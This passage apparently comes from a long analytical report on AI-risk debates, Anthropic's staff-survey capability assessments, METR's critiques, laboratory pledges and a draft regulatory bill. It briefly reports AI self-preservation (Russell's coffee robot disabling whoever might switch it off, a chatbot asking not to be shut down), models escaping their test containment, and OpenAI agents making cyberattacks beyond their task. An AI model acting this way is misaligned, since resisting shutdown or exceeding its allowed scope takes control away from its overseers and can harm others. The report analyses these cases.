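The sceptical colleague in the 2019 exchange was Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun thinks fear of an AI takeover rests on a technical mistake. In an article written that year with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate, which humans acquired through evolution and engineers need not build into a machine.

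Russell argues that a robot could have reason to protect itself without any wish to dominate. His usual example is a robot that must fetch coffee and can't do so if someone switches it off. LeCun replied that this reason would disappear once the robot had delivered the coffee. He also thought designers would have to be extremely foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or to leave themselves no way of correcting it. Russell answered that in a simple mathematical model, a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee will disable anyone who might switch it off, even though it has no survival instinct.

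Both can be right about the robot, because a machine with only that goal would resist, but one whose designers had foreseen the problem might not. Their main disagreement is about how reliably engineers will foresee bad behaviour and correct it in time. Gates's interviewees made a similar prediction when they expected testing to reveal any problems.

LeCun has also long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, because they understand the physical world poorly and can't plan well. He expects a different kind of system to reach it, one with explicit goals and built-in limits that engineers will improve gradually, as they did with jet engines.

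The break-ins of 2026 are evidence against LeCun's confidence in designers, since skilled engineers at two leading companies failed to keep their models inside the tests. They don't refute the rest of his case, because he can reply that these were language models, which he considers the wrong design, and that engineers learn from failures. His argument would be weakened more if systems built his way also evaded their limits, or if language models gained the abilities he thinks they can't have.

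### Explaining the other side's psychology

Bengio's explanation does not account for why LeCun is unworried while Bengio and Hinton are worried. All three have devoted their lives to AI and would have to accept that their work was dangerous, so the same motive should have kept them all calm. Attributing LeCun's view to pride and Bengio's to honesty only restates which of them the speaker agrees with.

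A sceptic could explain Bengio's alarm just as easily. Someone who fears AI may enjoy feeling important when warning the world, and public warnings are hard to withdraw. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation for developing AI safely, so his reputation and institution now depend partly on the danger being real. LeCun has founded a company to develop his preferred alternative to language models. Like MacKenzie's bomber supporters, he has a rival technology to promote, though this doesn't make his doubts wrong.

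Bengio accepts that such biases may affect his own thinking, and asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He considers being certain of doom as unscientific as ridiculing it. The affect heuristic supports applying this scrutiny to both sides, since feelings can bias people toward either view. Someone's motives are a reason to check their argument more carefully, but only checking it can show whether it is sound.

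Joep Meindertsma, founder of the campaign group PauseAI, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety, both consider themselves AI "doomers". They spent much of an online dialogue discussing why other people deny the danger, but warned that doomers also have delusions and unhealthy ways of coping, and that it is easier to see the other camp's faults than one's own.

### The strain of working on catastrophe

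Their dialogue also describes how people react when the danger feels personal. Meindertsma had thought about AI safety for about seven years without feeling afraid. After seeing GPT-4 and imagining how a disaster might affect his own life, he cried often for about two months and compared the experience to grief. Ivanov had panic attacks after reading a conversation in which a Google chatbot appeared to ask not to be switched off.

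Meindertsma thinks AI safety attracts people who can discuss frightening possibilities without feeling frightened, because they can study the subject comfortably. If he is right, a safety researcher's calm is weak evidence of how large they think the risk is. A manager who judged warnings by the emotion behind them would then underestimate those from safety researchers.

Fear can lead to more work or to less. Ivanov said his anxious temperament gave him a stronger urge to act, although he also found safety work fun. Meindertsma felt responsibility rather than enjoyment, and sometimes had to avoid the subject to function. Some of Ivanov's clients were so anxious that they couldn't work, which made them more anxious. Others feared for their children or expected to die young. These accounts come from a campaigner, a therapist and people who sought therapy, so they can't show how common such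 distress is in safety work.

A laboratory could lose its most worried staff to exhaustion as well as to protest, and either loss would leave its review panels less worried about risk. Resignation essays explain only the departures in protest. To measure departures from exhaustion, a laboratory would need to ask people who moved to other work or took long leave whether anxiety about AI contributed, and compare their earlier risk estimates with those of colleagues who stayed.

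## Staff opinion as evidence in companies' risk assessments

Anthropic has used its employees' opinions as formal evidence about whether a model is dangerous. It asked technical staff whether a new model could do a junior researcher's job, and cited their answers when it concluded that the model had not crossed a capability threshold.

### Why Anthropic asked its staff

A model would reach the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company could no longer assess the risks in time. Anthropic had relied on automated tests to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, since a model that fails at short research tasks can't do a whole research job. This reasoning works only while models fail the tests. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 0.604 on a set of research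 tasks, just above the 0.6 limit for ruling the threshold out. It also made a piece of code run 252 times faster; a person would need about eight hours to make it 200 times faster.

Passing these tests doesn't show that a model can manage an ambiguous project for weeks, so the results could no longer confirm or rule out that ability. Staff who use a model every day see failures that short tests miss, so asking them is a sensible next step. Anthropic had already listed a staff survey among its evaluations of an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5.

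For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of its programming tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. The company decided in advance to count the model as below the threshold if under half of the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its effect on productivity was below threefold. The median was twofold, and nobody thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two people called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The rule was lenient, since the model could have counted as below the threshold even if eight of the 18 had thought it could completely automate a junior researcher.

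| Model | Staff asked | How Anthropic chose them | First answers | Follow-up | Weight in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18 | Mostly the heaviest users of Claude Code | None said it had crossed the threshold | None reported | Supported other evidence |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | A broader mix, including infrastructure staff | 2 "already possible", 3 "likely" within three months, 11 "unlikely" | With the five who did not answer "unlikely" | Primary evidence |
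| Mythos Preview | 18 | Not stated | 1 "already", 4 a 50% chance within three months | None | Secondary to a senior official's judgement |

### Sixteen people and Opus 4.6

By February 2026, the tests were even less useful. With experimental scaffolding (software that organises a model's work and gives it tools), Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup on the coding task, well above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of human work. Anthropic wrote that its conclusion now rested "primarily" on a staff survey.

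The survey asked whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would probably turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 participants said that this was likely or already possible. Some of the five had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card listed the original answers but summarised the result as 0 of 16.

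METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, found that one of the five participants had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it was inaccurate to say that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but dropped this objection from the final review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

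Contacting only the people who gave the alarming answer can bias a survey even if nobody puts pressure on them. Suppose 4 of 16 employees believe a model could replace a junior researcher, and a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The survey then records six yeses, three of them mistaken. If the company checks only those six, it corrects the three mistakes and reports three yeses, missing the fourth believer, who mistakenly said no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

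METR objected more strongly to the available answers. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 45 per cent chance and one who saw almost none would tick the same box. Ana and Ben, the invented reviewers who disagreed about a release because they estimated 2 and 3 per cent, would have ticked it too. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage. It also wanted more participants. Even if 16 employees are a random sample and all of them say no, as many as 17 per cent of the whole staff could plausibly disagree (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05).

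Anthropic had set no limit in advance this time, though it expected a model at the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses". The original answers would have satisfied its November rule, since fewer than half of the respondents (five of 16) said yes and the median productivity estimate was again twofold. The follow-up therefore changed how strong the evidence looked more than the likely decision, because a unanimous no is much more reassuring than an eleven-to-five split.

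METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, similarly thought that releasing the model was right but that the evaluation process was breaking down.

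### From a survey to an official's judgement

Anthropic staff gave almost the same first answers about Claude Mythos Preview as they had about Opus 4.6. One of 18 participants thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but did not hold one. Its result for Mythos Preview therefore included the five dissenting answers, whereas its summary for Opus 4.6 counted no dissenters.

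By then the survey mattered less. Anthropic had rewritten its safety framework, and a model now met the threshold if it could either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers or dramatically accelerate progress, for example by doubling its pace. The company's conclusion that Mythos Preview could not replace these staff rested mainly on a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the framework. The officer based this judgement on conversations with employees and observation of their work, in effect collecting and weighing staff opinions informally. Anthropic admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

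Anthropic also used staff opinion in its argument about acceleration. In another survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the geometric mean was about fourfold. Under the November rule, a median that high would have prevented Anthropic from ruling out the old threshold. But research also depends on computing power and has diminishing returns, so Anthropic estimated that the fourfold gain increased overall progress by less than twofold. It thought a doubling would take roughly ten times as much productivity.

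This conclusion depends heavily on the elasticity of progress, which is how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. In a simple model,

progress multiplier = productivity multiplier ^ elasticity.

If doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold gain in productivity, the elasticity is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain multiplies the pace by only 1.3. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same staff answers would imply a doubling. Two executives who accept every survey answer could therefore still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

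It is also unclear what staff meant by "fourfold". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a literal interpretation, in which Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour. Employees might instead have been thinking only of tasks that suit AI, or counting work they would never have done by hand.

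Anthropic also used staff testimony to support its claim that AI had contributed little to the recent speedup in its models' improvement. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances and considered this its most direct evidence, but could not publish the details. The researchers knew how they had done the work, but they were also dividing the credit between themselves and a tool. Anthropic separately investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions and found the contributions smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. It acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias.

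When Anthropic assessed Opus 5 in July 2026, its most important evidence was again its own everyday use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers. It did not report a staff survey. It also cited an index of benchmark scores and internal measures of acceleration that include staff productivity estimates, but it published little of the internal data, for competitive reasons. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objected that the tests were saturated and the decision rested on "vibes". When the company released Opus 5.5 in September, it again reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI.

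METR could find the faults in the Opus 4.6 survey because it could examine the questions, the answer options and the count. Outsiders have much less to examine when a company relies on an executive's general impression, though such an impression may well be more accurate than a poor survey of 16 people.

### What could bias the answers

Employees who answer these surveys have reasons to say either yes or no. Many own shares in the company, and a "yes" might lead to expensive safeguards or a delay, but it would also advertise a very capable product. Anthropic's eventual announcement that it had met its acceleration threshold came in a filing for its stock-market listing. Employees also have a reason to say yes if they are proud of the model, though pride in their own skill may make them reluctant to admit that software could do a colleague's job.

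Participants in the Opus 4.6 survey also read in its opening line that it was one of Anthropic's "main inputs" for ruling the threshold in or out. Anthropic labelled the table containing the crucial question as covering abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it plausible that this wording encouraged answers that made the model look less capable. Anthropic contacted individual participants about their replies, so the people running the survey could evidently identify who had given them.

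A "yes" would have had limited consequences in this case. For a model above the threshold, the framework required a level of security that Anthropic already had in place and a written argument that the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had promised to write this argument for Opus 4.6 whatever the survey found, so employees who knew about the promise had less reason to avoid a "yes". In that document, Anthropic put the risk at "very low but not negligible".

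Nobody has measured how much any of these influences changed the answers. The courtroom experiments on self-serving bias suggest that honest people would be affected without noticing. A company could test the effect of wording by randomly giving half its staff a neutral version of the survey, although 16 people would be far too few.

### METR's developer trial

People can misjudge AI's effect on their work even when they have nothing to gain from the answer. In 2025, METR published a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

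The slowdown is now a poor guide to the effect of AI, because the programmers used tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that METR began later that year, programmers from the first trial needed an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect or caused a slight slowdown. METR also considered them unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for that reason, and these may have been the tasks where AI helped most. In February 2026 METR said that it would redesign the experiment and that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier.

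The trial is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR cited the trial when it doubted that Anthropic's staff could give accurate answers. But the programmers in the trial thought AI was more helpful than it was. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have been too ready to say that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, so their answer that it could not would be more reassuring than it seemed. They may not have made the same mistake, because predicting what a model could do after three months of improvements is a different task from estimating how long one's own work took.

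A survey that METR (2026) published in May suggests that knowing about the problem may make people more cautious. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, which METR thought might be because they remembered the earlier gap between perceived and actual productivity. They may instead do work that AI helps with less, and a lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. Students in the courtroom experiments, by contrast, did not become less biased when they learned about self-serving bias.

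### Other ways to measure the same thing

Anthropic has since published an automation index, which rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. In September 2026, the company announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It noted that its own models had made the ratings. A model can rate far more work than 16 busy people can, and its ratings aren't biased by owning shares in the company. But it may overlook the same things as the model whose work it is rating, and Anthropic still chooses the categories. The company could check the ratings by having people and a rival's model rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the first scores.

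The index also measures something different from the threshold. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would take 74 per cent as long, a speedup of only 1.35 times. The true speedup could be higher because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or lower because people have to check Claude's work.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set this milestone and measured its own progress towards it. The word "intern" might suggest more independence than the system has, since a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's AI agents completed successfully. A company announcing a milestone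 has an incentive to judge its model capable, because success makes its product look better, while a company trying to rule out a threshold has the opposite incentive. Asking the same staff to judge the same model for each purpose would show how much the purpose affects their answers.

Outside reviewers have less of a stake in the result, but they depend on the company for access. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the February report, although it made no redactions and let METR disclose throughout that it was carrying out a review. The published review was critical, which is some evidence that Anthropic didn't use the veto to hide criticism. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information. For Mythos 5, Anthropic could cite METR's testing, which was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model remained well below the company's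 engineers in AI research. Such tests don't depend on what employees believe, but they will have the same problem as Anthropic's own tests if models begin to pass all of them.

A better staff poll would still be useful, because employees know things about a model that outsiders don't. An outside organisation could publish the questions and the rule for interpreting the answers before anyone has used the model, then collect anonymous answers, as percentages, from a random sample of technical staff. Because the answers would be anonymous, the company couldn't contact individuals who had misunderstood a question, so it would need to test the wording first or clarify it and ask everyone to answer again. The poll could also ask for a few predictions to check three months later, such as whether the model will complete a particular week-long project without help. The company would then learn whose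 opinions to trust when it assesses the next model.

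## Public statements by laboratory leaders, compared with conduct

The leaders of frontier laboratories have talked publicly about the dangers of AI for years, whereas outsiders learn what employees think of a model only if the company tells them. Anyone can therefore compare what leaders said with what their companies did afterwards. This comparison can show that a company broke a promise, but it is weaker evidence that a promise influenced what the company did, because the company may have kept it for some other reason.

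### Four ways a statement could affect decisions

A public statement might bind the speaker, because a chief executive who has promised to stop training dangerous models loses credibility with staff, customers and regulators by carrying on. The political scientist James Fearon called this tying one's hands. He distinguished it from sinking costs, in which a government shows it is serious by accepting a loss immediately. A company that delays a profitable model has sunk a cost by giving up revenue, but it can still rush out the next one.

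Statements about danger might also attract staff who share the concern and then press for caution from inside.

Public warnings by laboratory leaders might raise expectations that bring in money and rivals. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how forecasts about a technology help to make it happen. Harro van Lente, for example, described how a promise turns into a requirement once enough people believe it. Moore's law was a forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chipmakers treated it as a timetable because each expected its competitors to keep to it. A frightening forecast can work the same way. If a company warns that AI will soon automate research, its rivals also learn what they could lose by being late.

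In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product but predicts terrible results instead of wonderful ones. His targets were mainly academics and journalists, but critics of AI companies make much the same complaint about the companies' own leaders. The complaint applies even when the speaker is sincere, because a warning that a model could take over the internet also advertises the model as powerful.

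Finally, expressing concern might replace acting on it. People who hear a leader express concern may assume he is dealing with the problem, and he may feel he has done his part.

| Possible effect | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Binds the speaker | The company keeps its word when that is expensive | The company rewrites the promise once it might cost something |
| Attracts like-minded staff | Recruits cite the statement and change decisions | Recruits cite it, but decisions stay the same |
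| Raises expectations | Investors and rivals spend more because of it | Companies that say little about danger raise money just as easily |
| Replaces action | Warnings get stronger while conduct stays the same | Costly precautions follow the warnings |

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that the company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, so it might have had to stop while its competitors continued. Anthropic dropped this promise from the third version, in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, the company replaced the promise with safety goals that it publishes and grades itself against.

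Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training alone while competitors continued. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's new policy commits it to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but leaves it much less constrained by its own rules.

Whether Kaplan is right depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose four companies each contribute 2 percentage points to an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to 6 per cent. If its customers and engineers move to the other three, raising each one's contribution to 3 points, the risk rises to 9 per cent. If the pause persuades one rival to stop as well, the risk falls to 4 per cent.

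Anthropic's wider strategy assumes that rivals copy good practice, whereas Kaplan's argument assumes that they wouldn't copy a pause. Both can be true if companies copy precautions that are easy to adopt and ignore those that require large sacrifices. In that case, Anthropic's example would have the least influence on whether rivals adopt the most demanding precautions.

The policy did affect decisions while the pledge was in force. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with biological or similar weapons. Those protections allowed the release to go ahead. The pledge would have tested the company's resolve much more if they had not been ready.

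The blog post compares the policy's history with Anthropic's valuation, which was about $4 billion when the company made the pledge and $380 billion when it removed the pledge, but the blogger does not claim that one caused the other. Competition had also intensified, and by February Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that a model had reached the company's research threshold. Whatever its motive, Anthropic withdrew the pledge when it was becoming more likely to need it, which counts against the idea that the pledge constrained the company much.

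Anthropic suffered no obvious financial penalty for withdrawing the pledge. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, but revenue was growing so fast that their opinion of the pledge could hardly have affected the price noticeably. The damage to its reputation was clearer. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She had always thought the policy focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already do.

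Anthropic also delayed a release for safety reasons after removing the pledge. In the reply to Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduced, Amodei wrote that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. In Fearon's terms, the company sank a cost without tying its hands. The delay is evidence that its leaders take some dangers seriously, but it does not commit them to delaying again.

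### The argument for staying at the frontier

The general reason Anthropic's leaders give for building a technology they consider dangerous is that several companies can build powerful AI, so one company's withdrawal would not prevent it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that not building it would deny people the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models. He hopes Anthropic can start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially. He told Calvin that this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

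Some of the evidence supports him. Twelve companies now have safety frameworks, and Anthropic published one of the first. But governments had asked for such policies at a 2024 summit in Seoul, so Anthropic's example is only one possible cause.

Amodei also says that hiring spreads responsible practices between companies. Many recruits told him they had joined Anthropic because of such a practice, and he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. Those companies then became much more interested in the practice. His account suggests that safety statements attract staff and that rivals notice. However, thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite its safety practices whether or not these influenced them.

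Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*, and resigned when he concluded that even earnest safety work could not make the AI race responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising highly capable models, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are generally more worried. In TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he attributes their decision to keep building AI despite their worry to commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers are racing them.

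The frontier argument is weak because several companies can use it at once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also written about losing control of AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, he said that OpenAI was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, because it was the only way to stay at the frontier. If each company believes it must lead in order to be safe, every advance by one gives the others a reason to speed up. Van Lente's account of expectations would predict this even if everyone involved is sincere.

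Judging whether the strategy does more good than harm would require comparing the safety practices rivals adopt because of Anthropic with how much the company accelerates the race. Nobody has measured either. Anthropic could make its claim easier to test by naming in advance the practices it expects rivals to adopt within a year and saying what it will do if they don't.

### The pacing essay and the replies to it

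On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in the Hugging Face incident. He proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek a global arrangement.

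Altman replied the same day, in a post that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces. He agreed about pacing and wrote of the evaluators that "we will do the same". This promise is more useful than his general agreement because an outsider can later check who the evaluators are and what they have seen. Anthropic had already given METR access to a good deal of internal data.

OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some training, but it acted after failed tests and incidents with its agents, which would probably have led to delays whatever Altman had written. Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next training run as a precaution is more likely to have followed from a public statement. But the postponement was only six weeks, and Amodei had written in the essay that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

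Other actions by Anthropic do not fit the essay well. It released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September. Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", but thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October prospectus as making it central to the business plan. He also concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow down further only if the whole industry did.

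A promise to slow down if everyone else does requires no action until somebody organises the others, so two companies can both make it sincerely and continue at full speed. They have a legal reason to wait, since competitors who agree to develop products more slowly might break competition law, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. Even so, each company could publish the pace it would accept and the conditions under which it would start slowing down.

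Critics had long suspected that laboratory leaders talked about slowing down instead of doing it. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause in June, Marcus's *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* called it "cost-free" rhetoric, perfectly timed for the share offering. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* made a similar charge against OpenAI, whose statements had offered each audience something it liked without committing the company to change course. The delays that autumn make the strongest version of this criticism untenable, though they were small compared with the slowdown Amodei said he wanted.

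Spending on safety would be a better test of a laboratory's commitment than announcements. Anthropic said that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. One week doesn't show a trend, and some safety work needs little computing. A figure calculated the same way each year would show whether safety work grew along with the warnings. OpenAI's earlier promise of computing power for safety research also gave outsiders an amount to check.

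### The extinction estimate and the share offering

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, posted on X after Coxon resigned that there is a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He described this as his personal view, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe. He considered the risk from current models low.

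Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, according to *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* in the International Business Times. In its August assessment, the company had rated the catastrophic risks it examined as low, with less confidence than before. That assessment dealt mainly with existing models, while Hubinger was predicting what the whole industry might build in ten years, so the two don't contradict each other.

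Ten weeks later, Anthropic sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Critics have long suspected a connection between warnings about AI and investment. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The linguist Emily Bender told Vice (*AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*) that the statement looked like a media stunt that made the technology seem far more powerful than it was. After Hubinger's post, the computer scientist Wendy Hall suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the expected share offerings.

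Hubinger's post would have been an odd way to market the company, since he told potential investors that it had no plan for its most important technical problem. Coxon also denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, and said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press and express more fear in private. He is one witness, and he left because he disagreed with the companies, but he had no obvious reason to defend their sincerity.

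Anthropic wrote its prospectus for investors, so it is a better place to look for evidence that the company uses alarm as advertising. One risk factor warned that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers were irresponsible, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The draft that Reuters reviewed had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business. But American law requires companies to disclose material risks, and investors can sue over omissions, so lawyers have good reason to include everything. The warning is therefore little evidence of what Anthropic's leaders feel or what they expect investors to find attractive.

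Anthropic presented its technical progress much more enthusiastically to investors. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The technology analyst Rob Enderle had told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the productivity gains reported in Anthropic's June post on self-improvement were probably real, but that promoting them presented Anthropic to investors as the leader in a field that needed enormous funding.

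Claims about capability therefore seem more useful for raising money than claims about extinction. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had raised a comparable sum in June with a prospectus that had only about 38 pages on risks. The comparison is loose because SpaceX also sells rockets and internet access, but it suggests that a company doesn't need to warn of catastrophe to attract investors. Vinsel's criticism applies best when the two claims are inseparable, such as when a company says its models may soon improve themselves beyond human control.

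Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, have argued that humans must keep control of AI and that Anthropic is too willing to hand over authority. Business Standard reported that on 25 November Amodei dismissed some of this as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because their companies were also selling products that automated more tasks. He thought they should show their commitment through products and safety measures, which his own critics also ask of him.

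### The draft bill

Statements about regulation are easier to compare with conduct, because a company that lobbies has to say what it wants. In June 2026, Amodei argued that the government should have the power to block the release of dangerous models. On 16 October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill on the subject in Congress.

Under a bill Anthropic pitched to US lawmakers, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency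 could halt a model's development or use under the bill. The bill would also override some state laws. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The bill is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong federal law.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued that it did not. An order to stop would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. He was unsure whether even a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction in the following year would count as "present or impending". The estimate from Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, was of a similar size but spread over ten years, so the danger he fears most might not have qualified until it was too late.

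Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a reply that thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* examines point by point. Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, that its risk threshold came from existing California law, and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which earlier proposals had not allowed. Anthropic promised to revise the section on state laws. Amodei later agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

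Anthropic had particular reason to fear abuse of emergency powers, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought even someone who cares about safety might sensibly limit powers that a hostile president could misuse. He called Anthropic's draft bill fairly reasonable and more than other frontier laboratories had offered, but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House of Representatives. Wiblin accepted the concern and suggested letting state attorneys general go to the same court.

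Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting both too much regulation and too little. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the investor David Sacks called its strategy "regulatory capture", in which it uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow. Critics of the October draft thought Anthropic was protecting itself from enforcement. Both accusations could be correct, since a large company might prefer rules that burden small competitors and rarely stop its own work. But a critic who would attribute either a strict or a weak bill to greed is not using the bills as evidence. Anthropic's conduct is more informative. It chose narrow emergency powers after publicly asking for the government to be able to block releases, and it began to revise the draft after criticism. This suggests that its earlier statements constrained it a little, mainly because other people quoted them back.

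### The MisAnthropic Statement

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published an attack on the company called the MisAnthropic Statement. CAIS had also organised the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accused the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that Anthropic's leaders warned about self-improvement in public but boasted of it to investors as a competitive advantage.

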